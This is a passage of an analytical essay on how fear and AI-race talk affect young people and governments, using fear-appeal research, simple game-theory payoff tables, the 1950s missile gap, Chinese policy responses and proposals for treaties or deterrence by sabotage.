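In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found across 158 comparisons that fear appeals had more effect on what people did or intended to do when the message included a statement that the remedy works, such as a statement in a tetanus warning that a vaccine is the best protection. Telling people that they were capable of taking the recommended step made no clear difference.

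The usual explanation is that frightened people deal with the danger if a good remedy is available, and if not, they can still deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that people reacted most defensively to messages that frightened them strongly but gave them little reason to think they could do anything about the danger.

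It is hard to offer people an effective remedy in a warning about an AI war. A tetanus jab takes five minutes and demonstrably works, but nobody can promise a teenager who is worried about autonomous weapons that writing to a politician, joining a campaign or, eventually, voting will prevent a war. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals were more effective for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and political campaigning has to be repeated for years. An advertisement that asks people to "beat China" by typing in an email address offers a quick and easy action, but it gives them no good reason to think that taking it makes them safer.

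Antinuclear campaigners ran into the same difficulty. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, tells of a speaker who was describing the effects of a bomb when someone interrupted, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The article argues that most people were numb, rather than indifferent or terrified, and that more horror would make them more numb. It accepts that experiments generally found stronger fear more persuasive, but objects that those experiments were about things like brushing teeth and used volunteers who weren't very frightened to start with.

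Numbness is hard to test because a calm person and a person in denial look alike. The Harvard Crimson article accused the psychiatrists of treating anyone who wasn't scared as psychologically deficient. The evidence is better for the other half of the argument, that hope goes with action. Antinuclear activists in the studies Fiske reviews thought about nuclear war far more than other people did, but they also believed that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought a war was likely and couldn't be prevented, but they expected to live through it and reported little worry. Both groups had found something to do, though doing it may have made them confident as much as confidence led them to act.

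Having something to do doesn't necessarily make people calmer, though the distress that comes with it may be worthwhile. In the Finnish survey of the early 1980s, young people who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no chance of change.

### The costs of silence

Keeping quiet about AI and war may not spare teenagers from worrying about it. In 1983 Ursell Austin, a 16-year-old from Oakland, California, told a committee that she had first learned of nuclear bombs when she came across a television programme about Hiroshima one Saturday (Education Week, 1983). Her schools had never mentioned the subject, and she wondered whether her teachers thought it unimportant or were afraid. By then she was thinking about the bomb almost every day.

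Beardslee argued for teaching about nuclear war mainly because teenagers were already finding out about it in fragments, and were then alone with what they had found. In Sweden, 63 percent seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries, and 67 percent said they had received too little information or none. An adult's silence is even less likely to keep the subject from a child who has a phone. Young people will also live longest with whatever governments decide about military AI, and they can't take part in those decisions if nobody has told them what is at stake.

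Commentary gave the best reply, that children readily catch fear from adults and that a lesson meant to soothe them could instead frighten them. One campaigner quoted in *Scared stiff* reported this kind of effect, saying that many students left courses on nuclear war feeling "more impotent and depressed" than before because the courses dwelt on blast, fire and radiation. Beardslee knew of only preliminary evidence that any teaching programme helped, so the case for talking to children about nuclear war and the case against alarming them rest on similarly limited evidence.

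Rubin wants young people to get more context with frightening news and to learn to weigh risks instead of sorting everything into safe and dangerous. A teacher can look up the odds of a school shooting or a plane crash, but nobody knows the odds of an AI war. The teacher can still explain that a viral video of a robot army is fake, that reinstating the draft would take an act of Congress, and that experts disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence.

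## Can belief in an AI race bring about a race or a war?

Race talk may do more harm by changing what governments do than by frightening individuals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that both talk of an AI race and an actual race could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Such talk could also help start a race if governments speed up because they think a rival already has.

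Belief in a race can make AI development less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that powerful AI is quicker and easier to develop if safety is ignored, so a developer who fears coming second has a reason to move staff and computing power away from safety research. Secrecy makes this worse by making it harder for rival countries to cooperate on keeping AI under control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials who fear falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China, so even supporters of competition share this concern. Governments can resist the pressure, as three American states did by passing AI safety laws, but those laws mostly require openness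 rather than slower development.

### When trust decides whether governments race

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how a belief could bring about a race. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the side that is choosing. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

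| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, since racing is expensive and could end in war or in AI that nobody controls. But the worst outcome for either side is to hold back alone, because the other may end up dominant. This situation is an assurance game, and each side will race if it expects the other to.

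Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p is at least p + 2, which means when p is at least 2/3.

Talk of an AI race can make leaders more suspicious of the other side. A government that thinks its rival is 75 percent likely to hold back will hold back too, but if speeches and alarming reports lower that estimate to 50 percent, the government will race.

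Talk can also make being left behind seem worse. Suppose leaders become convinced that a rival's lead would be permanent, and so value holding back alone at −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, which is at least as much as racing only if p is at least 6/7, about 86 percent. A government that is still 75 percent sure of its rival's restraint will now race, even though the rival's behavior hasn't changed.

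The rival then faces a real race and has good reason to join it, so the belief comes true because people acted on it. Both sides get 2 when they could have had 4, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be afraid.

This argument fails if racing alone is the best outcome. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a side that races gets 5 rather than 4 when its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 when its rival races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference and calmer speeches won't prevent a race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects an American lead in superintelligence to make the world safer and freer may well see the choice this way, and so may a Chinese official who expects the same of a Chinese lead.

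In this model, frightening talk about a rival, such as "China is winning", pushes governments towards racing, but frightening talk about the technology, such as "nobody can control this", can push them towards restraint. Suppose leaders come to fear that any race would end in a loss of control, and so value racing at only 1, whether or not the other side races. Restraint then makes sense if the other side is at least 25 percent likely to hold back. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because a rival's runaway AI would also harm the side that held back.

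*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the right model for superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Read in the only order that fits the paper's argument, its payoff table gives a side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side also holds back is more than 1/9. The paper concludes that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement possible.

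The threshold is so low because being left behind is only one point worse than racing together. The paper says that the necessary level of trust falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a race, but that isn't always true. If mutual restraint were worth 6 and racing alone 5 in the first table, the gap between mutual restraint and a race would double from 2 to 4, but the threshold would still be 2/3. The threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and how much worse it is to be left behind than to race together. People who believe the race story think that being left behind would be far worse, so they have little reason to accept the paper's numbers.

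An example in the paper shows how much can depend on what leaders believe. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Washington will build. If it put the chance that China would build at 5 percent, it would hold back. An exaggerated report about China could therefore change the decision without changing anybody's values or the technology.

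Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker, but a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. American companies are also racing one another, so better relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't by themselves slow down a San Francisco company worried about a competitor in the same city.

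### The missile gap

A well-documented test comes from the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a dangerous lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The table compares forecasts from that period with the numbers that historians now accept. The forecasts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and two declassified intelligence estimates published by the Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

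| When | Who | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA forecast for 1960 | 100 |
| Late 1957 | US Air Force forecast for 1960 | 500 |
| Early 1960 | Joint estimate for mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Early 1960 | US Air Force forecast for mid-1963 | 640 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate for that month | 10–25 |
| End of 1960 | Actual number | 2 |
| 1961 | Actual number | 4 |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). So there was a gap of about ten to one in America's favour. (The article follows the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, in saying that the 1961 intelligence estimate had put the Soviet force at exactly four. The declassified text of the September estimate says 10 to 25 launchers, so American analysts were still too high even after their great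 correction.)

The analysts of 1960 were better at judging Soviet intentions than at counting missiles. They saw no sign of a crash programme and doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for one. The Air Force disagreed because it thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority". By September 1961, most analysts had concluded from new information that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and concentrate on developing a better one.

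Part of the trouble was that, until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it probably would. The same confusion is possible with AI. China could pool its computing power in a single project, but that doesn't show it has done so or is likely to.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he said that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." A rival that wants to look strong may welcome exaggerated beliefs about its power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

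Some Americans benefited too. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular idea that nobody had told Kennedy about doubts about the gap. The CIA had an interest in defending itself, but its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) reasonably argues that although the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis, the surge in Soviet missile and space flights from 1957 had already influenced analysts, politicians and the public.

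In his first State of the Union message, Kennedy announced that he had ordered faster work on "our entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). A memorandum published by the Office of the Historian proposed adding about $2 billion to a defence budget of $41.8 billion for the 1962 fiscal year, a rise of nearly 5 percent that covered all the armed forces. According to Time's *Defense*, Kennedy's programme included ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles, for a total of 29, and 150 more Minuteman ICBMs. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, said that the country had more than 850 land-based ICBMs and that its ready-to-fire nuclear power had tripled in four years (Time).

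Belief in the missile gap can explain only part of this build-up. Official belief in the gap began to fade within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, and the September estimate removed most of what was left, yet the United States went on adding missiles. Once the military had begun large programmes, it could continue them without the original reason. Officials also had other reasons to want missiles on submarines, which could survive a surprise attack and made it less urgent to fire first.

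The mistake would have been fully self-fulfilling only if it had also made the Soviet Union race. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, described such a process in a 1967 speech on missile defences, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He said that if the United States built a heavy shield, the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overcome it. The American build-up of the early 1960s may similarly have made the Soviet one larger or faster, but a Soviet build-up was coming whatever Kennedy did. Soviet engineers had begun urgent work on the new ICBM in about 1958, and in September 1961 the analysts already expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

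The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to the lesson that many people drew from this history. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that after the missile gap, which lasted about three years, the United States spent a much longer period underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. He also noted that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its high level of 1956 to 1961. The number of missiles could still have risen if they were cheaper than the bombers they replaced, but the fall in spending is evidence against a simple story in which fear makes both sides spend more every year.

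The missile gap therefore supports a modest version of the self-fulfilling argument. A false belief about a rival helped speed up a real build-up, and correcting the belief didn't reverse it. The episode doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have stayed at four missiles if the Americans had been better informed.

### How China has responded to American race talk

There is less evidence about whether American talk of a race is now speeding up China's work on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, but gives no example of a Chinese decision caused by it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* likewise argues that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously.

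In public, Beijing has mostly responded by criticising Washington's "cold war mentality" and offering to cooperate. On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. The conference is held every year, so the proposal was probably not a response to the plan. The proposal also required little of China and made it look more reasonable than the United States to countries that don't want to choose a side. Still, China did not use the conference to announce a race of its own, though it easily could have.

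Chinese talk about superintelligence has grown since then. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". The next year AGI appeared in the five-year plan, and China's leaders called for faster AI development and more self-reliance.

That is the order of events one would expect if American talk were influencing China, but it has other possible causes. AI improved enormously over the same period, so people everywhere had more reason to discuss superintelligence. Chinese companies also want to attract investors and researchers, and big ambitions help with both. American export controls barred Chinese companies from buying some chips, which gave Beijing a strong reason to seek self-reliance whether or not Americans talked about a race.

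China has also influenced the United States, since American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, the year China released its national AI plan. Each country can use the other's statements to justify going faster, so it is hard to say who started it.

Better evidence would be a Chinese document or speech that cites American plans as the reason for a particular decision, such as a new budget or a national computing project. Without that, it is reasonable to think American race talk strengthens the position of Chinese officials who want to move faster on AI, but nobody can say by how much.

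### From fear of a permanent lead to war

A government can tolerate being behind a rival if it expects to catch up, but it has more reason to fight if it thinks the rival's lead will soon become permanent. An attack meant to stop a rival before it grows too strong is called a preventive war, and *The Manhattan Trap* explains how a race to superintelligence could lead to one.

Nuclear powers deter each other because neither can destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. A superintelligence might find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The country that had it could then threaten its rivals without fear of retaliation. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to reach that point, they might attack American data centres or chip factories while they still could. They could start with cyberattacks or conventional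 weapons, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear ones. American leaders could reason the same way about a Chinese project.

An example with invented numbers shows why the word "permanent" matters. Suppose leaders consider permanent domination by a rival as bad as nuclear war. They think an attack has a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear war and, if it doesn't, a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project. If they put the project's chance of success at 10 percent, waiting carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and attacking carries 24 percent, so they wait. If they put it at 60 percent, waiting carries a 60 percent risk and attacking 44 percent, so they attack. The two choices are equally risky when the project has a one in three chance of success.

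If the same leaders thought domination would be temporary, and only half as bad as nuclear war, the project would need a two in three chance of success before an attack made sense. Race talk can therefore make war look more attractive by persuading leaders that a rival is close to superintelligence, or that they could never recover from a rival's victory.

Some Americans who want their country to lead in AI have said publicly that the lead could last. Dario Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that military superiority through AI might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. Amodei was describing a hopeful future for democracies, but a Chinese or Russian general could read the phrase as a threat.

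The Manhattan Trap also says that a country could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be less reason to hurry. The country might keep its project secret, but data centres of the size it would need are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would have to be so close that anyone who spent time on safety would risk losing.

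The paper cites a war game in which trailing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leading one. But players don't have to live with the consequences, so they may attack more readily than a real government would.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power because of something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and an AI that was visibly and rapidly improving itself would be harder to dismiss.

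If disbelief in superintelligence is helping to prevent a war, warning leaders about it is risky. They need to take it seriously to agree on limits, but taking it seriously also gives them more reason to attack. Describing superintelligence as a danger to everyone at least avoids telling a rival that the plan is to use it against them.

A war could also begin without anyone planning to stop an AI project. AI strength is hard to measure, so two countries may each believe they are stronger and refuse to back down. One may not know that hackers have already damaged its systems. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims it as part of China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with only one winner raises the risk of conflict there. But Taiwan was a flashpoint long before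 talk of an AI race, so such talk is more likely to worsen a crisis there than to create one.

Specialists disagree about when the danger would be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a debate over whether to worry more about the race itself or about the period before AGI, when nobody knows who is close.

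### Agreement or threatened sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both predict that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals, but they propose different responses. The first recommends that countries agree not to build superintelligence and check that nobody is cheating. The second proposes deterrence through the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres.

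In the game described earlier, an agreement with inspections mainly raises each side's confidence that the other is holding back. It works best if both sides prefer mutual restraint to winning. Deterrence can work even if they don't, because it makes racing alone less attractive. When racing alone was worth 5, no amount of trust could prevent a race. If the threat of sabotage lowered that value to 3, restraint would again be the better choice at trust levels above 2/3, and if it lowered the value to 1, that threshold would fall to 2/5. A country that held back would also be less afraid of being left behind, since it could still stop its rival.

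But sabotage requires good information and good judgement in a crisis. Each side has to decide when a rival's ordinary AI research has turned into a bid for superintelligence. In early 1960, American analysts predicted a Soviet missile force at least 35 times larger than the real one, and missiles are much easier to count than AI progress is to measure. If Washington had promised to attack once the Soviet Union had 100 ICBMs, it might have started a nuclear war when the Soviets had only four. A rival might also doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power's data centres. If it goes ahead and no attack comes, both sides are back in a race, with their armed forces on alert.

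An agreement also needs good information about whether each country is complying. The Manhattan Trap predicts that satellites will spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need, with help from auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. But inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is keeping its promise without learning its military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom the paper cites, think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

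The paper accepts that a treaty covering all AI would fail because armies and businesses use much the same software, but it argues that a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI. That may be too optimistic. The companies closest to AGI are training the same models they sell to offices and schools, and better algorithms could eventually let developers use less conspicuous hardware. The Perry World House collection also argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

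Governments can use agreements and threats together. An agreement is more believable if cheating has consequences, and threats are less dangerous if both sides have agreed on what is forbidden. But a government that relied only on threats would need to judge its rival correctly every time.

### The danger of too much calm

Playing down a real rivalry can also be dangerous. In the first version of the game, a side that holds back while its rival races gets 0, the worst result. A government would be making that mistake if it ignored good evidence of a Chinese crash programme because it had heard that all such claims were hype. Its calm might also encourage an aggressive rival to take more risks.

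The atomic bomb shows how hard the choice can be. American scientists pressed for the Manhattan Project because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme, so they had almost no competitor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still thinks they were right to go ahead, because they couldn't have known this. The Lowy Institute says the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less sure that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War.

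The Manhattan Project shows how a mistaken race can waste resources and help a rival. According to the Bulletin, the project took 0.4 percent of American national output in 1944, and the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing the results. A hurried American superintelligence project might similarly give China something to steal. Good spies could have told the scientists of 1942 that they had time, and warned the Americans of the 1960s that the Soviet force was growing faster than they thought.

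Lawfare takes a sensible middle position, accepting that a lead in AI can benefit the United States and is worth protecting, but arguing that this doesn't justify dropping the usual cost-benefit analysis. Leaders can fund spies, protect their laboratories from theft and keep their armed forces strong without telling the public that losing would end freedom.

Rival governments can also share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A method for keeping a superintelligence under control would be worth sharing for the same reason, since no country gains if its rival loses control of one. Some methods might also help the rival build more powerful AI, so governments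 would have to choose which ones to share. But sharing doesn't require either side to trust the other to hold back.
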